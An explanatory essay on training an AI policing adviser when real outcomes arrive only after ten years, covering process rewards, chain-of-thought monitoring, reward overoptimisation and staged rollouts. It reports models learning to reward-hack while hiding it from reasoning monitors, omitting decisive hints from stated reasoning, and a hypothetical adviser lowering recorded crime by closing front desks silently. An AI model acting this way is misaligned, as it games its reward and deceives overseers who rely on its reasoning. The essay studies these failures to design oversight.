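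Nobody has established which habits of reasoning lead to good policing policy. Forecasting research shows that a sensible habit can easily help less than expected. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems questions about past events and only the articles available before a chosen date. Some systems also had to graph the likely causes before answering.

| | Correct without a causal graph | Correct with a causal graph |
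|---|---|---|
| No search for evidence | 58.7% | 56.6% |
| Search for evidence | 68.8% | 64.4% |

Searching made the forecasts more accurate, but drawing a causal graph did not. A panel might well have rewarded both, since an explicit account of causes looks like careful work. Among the systems that searched and drew graphs, correct forecasts identified more of the events that turned out to matter. But Chi and colleagues compiled the list of those events afterwards, so nobody could reward a forecast about 2036 this way until the events had happened.

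### Rewarding a forecaster's method

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that trained a fairly small language model by rewarding its forecasting habits directly. The training algorithm never received data on whether the forecasts came true. The model researches a question in stages. At the end of each stage, it writes its evidence, current probabilities and next tasks in a notebook, and it starts the next stage with only the question and the notebook.

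Another AI then grades each stage with a rubric, a written list of criteria covering five areas: searching, use of evidence, inference, probabilities and the accuracy of the notebook. Each area has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. If a stage earns 5, 4, 3, 4 and 6 points out of 6 in the five areas, its reward is 22/30, or about 0.73. Serious violations, such as inventing a fact, reduce the reward to −1 however good the rest is.

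The team had already trained the model to use the notebook, so the table shows what the rubric added. The team used two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, DeepSeek's method of comparing attempts at the same problem. Lower Brier scores are better, as are higher scores on FutureX, a set of questions about the coming week.

| | ForecastBench, Brier score | Polymarket questions, Brier score | FutureX, picking the right options |
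|---|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 0.192 | 0.162 | 67.9 |
| Rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 67.7 |
| Rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 73.5 |

This is the best evidence here that rewarding a method can improve results that weren't used in training. PPO's model beat much larger models on the first two tests, although prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.134. But the gains are uneven, and the tests were small, with 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket. The same rubric helped PPO much less without the notebook. The Brier score on ForecastBench barely changed, from 0.198 to 0.197, and the share of correct Polymarket forecasts fell from 70% to 65%.

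Before training anything, Chai and colleagues looked for reasoning errors in 150 forecasts by leading AI systems. Forecasts with errors were right about as often as those without. The team concludes that luck prevents outcomes from revealing bad reasoning. But the errors people noticed may have had little effect on accuracy. The 150 forecasts covered only 30 questions, too few to tell which explanation is right. If the errors had little effect, a panel that carefully penalised them would improve the adviser's essays without improving its policies.

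They show mathematically that an ideal rubric would reward each stage by the change it makes in the expected final score. A search that raises the expected score from 0.60 to 0.70 should earn 0.10. On average, training on such rewards pushes the model in the same direction as training on final results, with less noise from luck. But the proof assumes that the rubric is calibrated this way, and checking that requires final results. Chai's team could test its rubric within weeks, because the Polymarket questions resolved the next day and many of the training questions resolved within a week.

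The city could at least test whether the rubric's benefit lasts as the delay grows. It could train one forecaster with the rubric and one without, then compare them on questions that resolve after a week, a month and a year. A steady advantage would be some reason to trust the same habits over ten years. If the advantage shrank quickly, the city would find that out within a year instead of waiting ten.

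### Checking claims by machine

An AI judge may make mistakes or reward good presentation. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoid this with verifiable process supervision, in which a program checks specific claims in the reasoning. They first taught language models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format that covers what each candidate move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. The program finds these claims by their position in the text and compares them with the rules of chess and a strong engine's analysis.

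The reward combines the quality of the chosen move with the accuracy of the claims. The weights change during training so that the kinds of claim the model gets wrong most often count for more. "Consistent" in the table means the model chose the move its own analysis rated highest.

| Model and training | Best move chosen | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for moves only | 53.4% | 72.1% |
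| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for moves and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rewarded for moves only | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rewarded for moves and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% |

Before this training, both models were consistent at least 96% of the time. Rewarding only the moves more than doubled how often they found the best move, but it made their explanations much worse. After it, the second model contradicted its own analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. Rewarding the claims as well fixed the explanations without reducing accuracy.

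A much smaller model showed the same pattern on school mathematics. Accuracy was 76.0% when only answers were rewarded and 76.3% when the arithmetic was rewarded too, but the share of correct calculations rose from 65.8% to 90.5%.

As in Uesato's experiment, better reasoning barely improved the answers. That matters less when the aim is to let people inspect a decision. A city council has good reason to want an adviser whose stated reasons match its recommendation, though the match wouldn't necessarily make the recommendation better. Kim and colleagues also rewarded good moves throughout, and they had an engine that could evaluate each position. The city has neither for a ten-year plan, but it could use the method for the adviser's calculations, quotations and descriptions of past trials.

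### Good decisions that nobody can explain

Some excellent decisions, like Move 37, don't come with reasons that a person can check beforehand. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an AI that designs computer chips. It can learn to arrange a chip's components from measurements of power use and area, but supervising its process would require detailed expert knowledge of chip layout. An experienced officer may sense that a street is about to turn violent without being able to say why. If the adviser had to justify every recommendation in short steps, it would lose such insights.

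The objection is serious for chip design, where measurements are quick and cover most of what designers want. Uesato's team recommends outcome supervision in such cases, and process supervision when there is no reliable and complete measure. A police officer's sense of a street also comes from feedback, because the officer finds out the same night whether there was a fight. Nobody has had the hundreds of ten-year trials needed to develop a similar instinct for policing policy.

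An AI might still pick up something like that instinct from reading the histories of thousands of cities. The panel could then treat each hunch as a single step and ask for the AI's track record. If its unexplained forecasts about other cities have been right 70% of the time after two years, the panel can give the next one some weight, but less if it is about 2036.

The city could also divide the work by how soon results arrive. An opaque model could predict next week's emergency calls, since its errors would show within days. The adviser would have to give checkable reasons for decisions that use those predictions but take longer to show results, such as whether to replace traffic stops with foot patrols.

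## Does rewarding good reasoning produce reasoning that only looks good?

A panel that rewards reasoning can score only what the adviser writes down. Many current models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Because the text is itself an output, rewarding it can change what the model writes without changing how it chooses its recommendation.

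### What training reinforces when two rewards conflict

Suppose the adviser earns 1 point if recorded crime falls next month. A grader also reads its reasoning and deducts half a point if it discusses lowering the figure by making crimes harder to report. An honest plan lowers recorded crime 40% of the time, while closing police front desks always does.

| What the adviser does | Average reward for the result | Penalty for the text | Total |
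|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes an honest plan | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Closes the desks and writes down why | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Closes the desks without writing down why | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the penalty, both ways of closing the desks earn 1 point, so training favours neither. With the penalty, the silent version earns half a point more than the open one. A penalty of 0.8 would make the open version earn less than the honest plan, but the silent version would still earn the most.

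The penalty could still work if the adviser never produced the silent version, because training can strengthen only what the model tries. The adviser might never produce it if the scheme were too complicated to plan without writing it down, but closing the desks is not that complicated.

### A penalty that Google applied by accident

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a similar case at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts in a training run accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and didn't feed into any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards to estimate what training on reasoning does.

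| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that the problem grew, although someone who read only the reasoning would have thought it was more than half solved. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, a much smaller decline than the 61% drop in vocabulary implies.

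In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly level. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway. At the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so reading it remained useful. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

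In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating could learn to stop writing about it while continuing to cheat.

### Silence without a penalty

The same year, MONA's developers discovered that in one run of their loan task they had reversed the sign of the penalty for mentioning nationality, so the agent would have earned more by mentioning it. The results were almost indistinguishable from those with the penalty.

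The researchers suspect that the model already strongly tended not to mention nationality in loan decisions, because ordinary safety training discourages open bias. If it almost never wrote the words that would have earned the bonus, training had almost nothing to reinforce. This explanation is a guess. The loan agent also had no private space for reasoning, so it left nationality out of text that it submitted, not out of private reasoning. But the accident does show that a model can leave a factor out of its stated reasoning without being directly penalized for mentioning it.

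This matters for the city because companies also train chatbots to be careful when they discuss ethnicity and crime. An adviser built on such a chatbot might not mention who lives in a district, even if its plan depends on that. A panel that offered a bonus for candour might then rarely have reason to award it.

### How often the reasoning matches what drove the answer

Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that the user favours answer B. If the model then switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The overall rate was 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

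These rates are imprecise because they depend on the classifier. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too wide for the classifier alone to explain.

Young also describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues rewarded models in a way that made them exploit hints more often. The models mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. So rewarding results alone can also lead models to do things they leave out of their reasoning.

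A model can easily leave a hint in a multiple-choice question out of its written reasoning, because it can follow the hint without reasoning through the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Otherwise it can be "performative", with the model writing on long after it has settled on an answer. One way to tell the difference is to insert an error into the reasoning and see whether it affects what follows. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does this and finds that task difficulty affects how much the written reasoning matters.

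*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why hard tasks should be different. A single pass through a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models at the time, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. To reason for longer, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language. But the model may still do some of the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

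Producing a ten-year policing plan takes a lot of reasoning, which is encouraging because the panel can read what the model writes down. But the step the panel most needs to see may be very short. A model could infer, without writing it down, that fewer places to report crimes would mean fewer recorded crimes.

### Leaving the reasoning unrewarded

The usual reply is to leave the reasoning out of the reward and use it only as evidence. Korbak and colleagues point out that ordinary training on results never scores the reasoning. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good, and the reasoning can contain things that would be penalised in an answer. When models exploit a flaw in their reward, their reasoning often reveals it, with phrases like "Let's hack".

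Researchers at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning detects more than one that sees only its actions. In other OpenAI tests, models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when asked to, which suggests they would struggle to hide something from a monitor. But Cheng notes that Google's Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most of any current model.

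Keeping reasoning out of the reward is also hard in practice. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case in which OpenAI found that some of its automatic graders had had access to models' reasoning. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for this but notes that its risk report did not rely much on reading the reasoning.

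OpenAI found no measurable harm. Graders gave nearly the same scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and a standard measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed about the same. This is consistent with Google's result, because Google penalized shortcuts that the model openly discussed in its reasoning, which put much more pressure on the reasoning than OpenAI's graders did.

The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion but points out that such measurements could miss rare effects. For example, if 1.5% of attempts are affected, and the model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of those, the grader might lower its score only in those cases, or 15 attempts in every million. Average scores would barely change, but training on this scale might still teach the model to stop mentioning it. The reviewer thinks there is roughly a 3% chance that something like this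 happened, which would matter because these rare statements are the most important ones for a monitor to see.

Training can also put indirect pressure on an AI's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that if raters can see the reasoning, it may affect how they rate the answer. This could easily happen with an AI that helps someone work out her values. If she reads its private notes, finds them unflattering and gives the reply a low rating, training may make later notes more flattering.

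Even using the reasoning to choose between models makes it less useful as evidence. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate advisers would manipulate crime records, and 20 of them mention this in their reasoning. If the city discards those 20, the share of manipulators falls from 30% to 12.5%. But the ten manipulators left don't mention it, so rereading their reasoning won't identify them.

Some future reasoning may not be in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If the report is right, models may no longer need to write out all the important steps, even on hard tasks.

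### The cost when there are no results

Leaving the reasoning unrewarded is fairly easy for a programming task, because automatic tests supply the reward. The city was considering rewarding reasoning because it has no results to reward. If it keeps the adviser's reasoning as evidence, it can't also use that reasoning to replace the missing results. It would have to go back to using approval of the plan or a forecast as the reward, and could use the reasoning only to notice when those go wrong. It would also have to give up methods like the forecasting rubric.

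Korbak and colleagues allow exceptions to the rule. They think process supervision might make models reason more safely and let people supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate. They say a developer might reasonably use it if it made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. The city would have trouble judging that trade-off, since the benefit to residents would take ten years to appear.

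### Judging a submitted argument

The city could instead let the adviser reason in text that no grader sees, then have it write a separate argument for the panel to check and score.

The dilemma mostly disappears for claims that the panel can check, because the panel wouldn't need that argument to describe how the adviser reached its recommendation. A mathematician's proof is no worse if the theorem began as a hunch. Likewise, if the staffing sums are right and the trial that the adviser cites took place in a similar city, those are reasons to adopt the plan, whatever led the adviser to it.

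An argument can still look good because of what it omits. A case for closing the front desks could consist entirely of true statements about rent and officers' hours, and every step would pass a check. Young found this kind of omission in models' answers. In a simple keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. Keywords are a crude measure, and an answer may leave things out just to be brief, but someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

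So the city would also want to read the private working. But if it deducted points whenever the working mentioned something that the argument left out, the working would affect the reward again, and the adviser could avoid the deduction by either adding the point to the argument or omitting it from the working. It would be safer to reject the plan and require every later submission to explain how its proposal would affect crime reporting. The panel could then score that explanation without looking at the working.

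The separation is incomplete because the same network writes both texts. Redwood Research notes that researchers have seen training on outputs change private reasoning too, and suspects that this may matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading. An adviser that learns to write reassuring submissions may therefore start to write reassuring notes. To check for this, the city could regularly give the adviser practice cases with an obvious way to manipulate the records, and measure how often it does so without mentioning it. If that rate rose as it did at Google, the city could go back to an earlier version of the adviser, as Korbak and colleagues suggest when reasoning becomes less informative.

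Another option is to reward reasoning that matches the model's behaviour, whether or not it looks good. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes tests that change the factors a model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies, and it proposes using these tests in training too. If the adviser writes that it chose foot patrols because trust is low, the city can rerun the request with only the trust level changed to high, which takes minutes and doesn't require waiting for results in 2036. If the adviser still recommends foot patrols, low trust probably wasn't the reason.

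But it tests only the factors that the adviser names. If the adviser doesn't mention residents' ethnicity, someone has to think of changing it to find out whether the plan depends on it, as the researchers did with nationality in the loan task. The test would also reward honest reasons even when they are bad. An adviser that wrote "this will lower recorded crime because fewer people will report it", and behaved accordingly, would earn the full reward, and the panel would still have to turn the plan down.

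## How hard can a substitute be optimised before real results arrive to correct it?

Approval, forecasts and judged reasoning all contain errors, and the city won't see the ten-year result of any plan until 2036. Until then, training and monthly decisions will keep favouring whatever is rated highest. A little of this selection helps, because a high rating is some evidence of a good plan, but too much tends to pick the plans whose ratings are most wrong.

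### Picking the best of many proposals

Suppose each plan has a true value V, and the city sees only a rating, V + E, where E is the error. V and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adviser writes n plans, and the city adopts the one with the highest rating. With ten plans:

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
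2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the top rating averages √2 × 1.54 = 2.18.
3. Half of the variance in ratings comes from true value, so on average half of any rating is real. The chosen plan has an expected true value of 1.09.

With 100 plans, the highest draw averages 2.51, the top rating averages 3.55, and the true value of the top-rated plan averages 1.77. The city therefore gets only half the rated value on average, but it still gains by considering more plans.

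Now suppose that 1% of plans are traps, with a true value of −2 and a rating near 8. Closing the front desks would be a trap if the city rated plans by recorded crime. A trap outscores every ordinary plan, so the city adopts one whenever the adviser proposes one. The chance that n plans include no trap is 0.99ⁿ, so the expected true value is

0.99ⁿ × (value without traps) − 2 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

For ten plans this is 0.904 × 1.09 − 2 × 0.096 = 0.79. For 100 plans it is 0.366 × 1.77 − 2 × 0.634 = −0.62.

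| Plans considered | True value, no traps | True value, 1% traps | Average rating of the chosen plan, 1% traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −0.62 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −2.00 | 8.0 |

The ratings keep improving down the table, but the true value peaks at 11 plans, and by about 60 the city would do as well picking a plan at random. If only one plan in 1,000 were a trap, the peak would come at about 70 plans. So the right amount of searching depends on how common traps are, which the city can't tell from the ratings.

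In this example, the city could guard against traps by rejecting any plan rated above 5, since an ordinary plan almost never scores that high. But if it trained the adviser with that rule in place, training would favour traps that score just under 5.

Slow feedback also lets the city repeat the mistake. If it picks one plan a month from ten proposals, it adopts a trap in 9.6% of months, which comes to 11 or 12 traps before the first ten-year result arrives. If the harm showed within a year and the city then learned to avoid such plans, it would adopt about one.

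### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

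They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which says how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original. For picking the best of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 10 answers gives d = 1.18 and choosing from 100 gives d = 1.90. Two curves fitted the large model's score R:

- Picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
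- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly errors reduce it later. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2, equivalent to choosing from about 150 answers, and returns to zero at d = 4. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

One test question was a riddle that asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but the large model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, its top answer was a pothole, which the large model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

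Gao and colleagues point out that random error can't explain the fall. If it were the only problem, true quality would keep rising with the rating, as it does in the version of the example without traps. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

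Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

More feedback does help, but slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models in the 2022 experiments were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the possible improvement depends on the amount of feedback. In their model, which also amounts to choosing among normally distributed options, the improvement is at most

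σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true values, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of options relevant to the question. If pM is 30, the city can't expect to improve on an average plan by more than 2.9 standard deviations, however hard it optimises. Increasing pM to 3,000 raises that limit only to 4.2.

They tested the formula by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people. The best achievable quality grew roughly as √(log M), although log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models.

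Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). When a city picks the best of n plans, K is close to log n, so the number of plans it can safely search grows roughly in proportion to its relevant evidence. A city that has ten-year results for a few dozen comparable reforms should probably search dozens of plans, and certainly not millions. This is only a rule of thumb, because the theory assumes that each option's value is unrelated to the others, whereas the results of an old patrol scheme give some evidence about a new one.

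### Stopping before the fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They paired true rewards with imperfect proxies and trained agents on the proxies, optimising harder and harder. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The proportion in real tasks could be very different, because these rewards were random.

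The explanation is geometric. Each reward rises fastest in a certain direction of change in behaviour, and the angle θ between two directions measures how much the rewards differ. At 0° they rank all policies identically. As long as θ is below 90° and nothing restricts the agent, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But eventually the agent reaches a limit on what is possible and has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A police department might first reduce recorded crime by giving idle officers useful work, which also makes people safer. Once all officers are busy, the easiest way to reduce recorded crime further may be to take fewer reports.

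The resulting rule is to stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the steepest gain possible. If the designer is confident that θ is at most 30°, training should stop when the gain is half as steep as it could be. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment. But because it assumes the worst proxy error the angle allows, it often stops training too soon, and on average 10% to 44% of the true reward was lost, depending on the type of world.

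The city's difficulty is finding θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from an expensive evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement. If the estimate of θ is too low, the result can be as bad as never stopping. They also sketch a procedure that pauses whenever the stopping rule applies, gets a better estimate of the true reward, and continues. This provably reaches the best policy, but for policing each new estimate would take at least ten years.

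They found that short-sighted agents suffered slightly less from the fall, which fits the case for myopic training, but the correlation was very weak.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves far from its original version. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping optimisation earlier. It did not improve quality at a given distance from the original, though Gao and colleagues caution that other settings might change this result.

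*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a similar point about more powerful systems. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Applying this result requires knowing the right amount, as with θ and the share of traps.

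### A business with delayed consequences

The city might hope that a capable adviser would notice a delayed harm and change its advice. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested something like this with SMB Bench, a simulator in which an AI buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning the AI can search the business's records, order stock and write notes for the following days. Its mistakes take time to show. When stock runs out, the AI can't see the sales the wholesaler missed, and in some versions restaurants that receive short deliveries order less for weeks.

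The team ran 16 leading models on six businesses, each under three sets of conditions. It compared the models with a fixed rule that ordered enough stock to cover recent demand plus a small buffer.

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
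| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule on average, and none did so in every run.

The models sometimes recognised the problem without promptly fixing it. The team examined 323 runs, by nine models, in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 runs, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. In only 12 of those did it also protect all six restaurant and catering accounts within three days. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs but never acted on it in that time. A related test suggests that acting would have helped. The team replayed episodes in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted that it should restock after running out, this time with those orders placed. The business did better by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

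An adviser's written warning doesn't guarantee that its next plan will be any different, so the city should make someone else responsible for acting on such warnings.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train a better buyer. They began with a small part of the job, restocking onions, and scored each morning's decision separately. Daily scores rose on the business used for training, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the higher scores did not carry over to other businesses. Products share delivery trucks, storage and cash, so an order that looks good for onions can be bad for everything else. Some early prototypes ordered so much that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter.

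The team then scored each attempt on profit for the whole quarter, including the costs that the onion score left out. The city can't do the same until its full results arrive in 2036. Until then, it can only look for errors using the results it has.

### 2026: old decisions and sealed results

Before the adviser starts, the city can run a **backtest**. It collects reforms from before 2016, has the panel or forecaster rate them without seeing what happened next, and compares the ratings with the known ten-year results. The comparison should focus on the highest-rated reforms, since a search would pick those. If the top ten of 200 old reforms did much worse than their ratings predicted, the city learns how much to discount a high rating.

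A backtest can expose a forecaster that is too optimistic about fashionable reforms, or an index that no longer predicts safety. It is much less likely to include a trap. If 1% of old reforms were traps, a sample of 50 would have a 61% chance of including none. The real share is probably below 1%, because the people who proposed those reforms weren't training against the city's ratings. An AI forecaster may also have read how the old reforms turned out, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

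The city should also **seal some results**, so that nobody uses them to build the ratings or train the adviser. It could set aside a fifth of the old reforms, along with a few measures of harm such as hospital records of assault injuries. Bansal and colleagues did this with their simulated businesses, developing their instructions on the fifth and opening the sixth only once, at the end. The trained buyer made $2,419 a quarter on the fifth and lost $4,495 on the sixth. The sixth was probably harder, since even GPT-6 Astra made only $1,969 there. But a stocking rule also contributed to the loss, because the team had tuned it on the fifth business, where a reliable supplier could deliver in one day, while the reliable alternatives on the sixth took two.

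A sealed test becomes less reliable the more the city uses it. If the city tests 20 worthless advisers and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the city keeps adjusting an adviser until it passes, it is optimising the adviser against the sealed results too.

A company whose AI helps people work out their values has no old decisions to backtest, but it can still keep some real results out of training. For example, a year after the advice, a human interviewer could ask a random sample of users how they feel about it. These interviews would detect regret, but not a change in values that users have come to like.

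### 2027: a few districts and a lottery

In the first year, the city could use a **staged rollout**, following the adviser's plans in only 4 of its 40 districts. It could also limit each month's choice to about ten proposals. This limit wouldn't detect problems, but it would reduce the damage from any that the other checks miss. If there are no traps, the limit would reduce the gain from 1.77 to 1.09, as in the earlier example.

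A year is long enough to catch harms that are quick and large. If the adviser closed front desks, recorded assaults would fall in the four districts while the sealed hospital records stayed the same. The city should decide beforehand how large a gap between the two measures will stop the rollout and who must stop it, because the models in SMB Bench seldom acted on what they had noticed. It should also put off anything it can't reverse, such as selling a police station, because starting small offers little protection if the plan can't be undone.

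The city should choose at random which districts go first. If it lets volunteers start, they may be the best-run districts, and the adviser will get credit for their existing strengths. When the panel finds several plans acceptable, a lottery among them also produces a fair comparison, much like the *Boston Globe*'s partly random discounts.

**Random variation** is the only one of these checks that directly measures what a plan causes, but it needs many districts. Suppose the city later expands to 20 districts and keeps the other 20 for comparison. If changes in safety scores vary between districts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. A plan would need a true effect of about 9 points for an 80% chance of a clear result, so the city would usually miss a harm of 4 points. It would also be misled if patrols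 merely moved crime into the comparison districts, or if a plan did harm only once the whole city had adopted it.

### 2028 to 2035: refitting on partial results

Slightly later results arrive each year, and the city can use them to **refit** the model that produces the ratings. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated refitting with small language models. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the current model's answers, fitted a new reward model and trained the language model against it. As in the earlier experiments, a larger reward model stood in for people.

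Refitting made the ratings much harder to exploit. In the first round, heavy optimisation eventually pushed the true score below zero. By the fourth, the true score stayed positive with every method tested for combining old and new information. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from repeated refitting in 2022. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds and refit between them, the formula for reinforcement learning gains a term, β × d × log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight. The term affects only the errors behind the eventual fall, so in this model refitting does not reduce ordinary random error.

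Wolf and colleagues found that refitting on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the newest, so the city should keep its old results. They also found that training worked best when each round restarted from the original model. Better ratings often failed to repair a model that had already learned to exploit the earlier ones. The city should therefore keep a copy of the adviser from before this training and restart from it after each refit.

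However, results from 2030 can correct only the city's predictions about 2030. A publicity drive whose main harm is a slow loss of experienced detectives may still look good after three years. The city should therefore leave some comparison districts untouched for the full decade, even if the adviser seems to be doing well and residents of those districts want to join in.

### 2036: the first real results

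The first ten-year results will cover plans that the adviser proposed and the city adopted in 2026 or 2027. By the time those results arrive, the city will have retrained the adviser several times. The results will show whether the plans worked and how far the early signs were wrong. They will be less useful for judging the retrained adviser, which may have learned to exploit different weaknesses in the ratings.

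From then on, new results will arrive every year, as each later year's plans reach their tenth anniversary. The city can therefore make corrections every year, but each one will concern decisions that are ten years old.

It may also need many corrections. Suppose the traps in the earlier example come in five equally common kinds, and each refit removes only one kind that the city has seen fail. With 100 proposals to choose from, the chance of adopting a trap would fall from 63% to 55% after the first refit. Choosing from only ten proposals would cut the chance to under 10%, and the city could do that in 2026.
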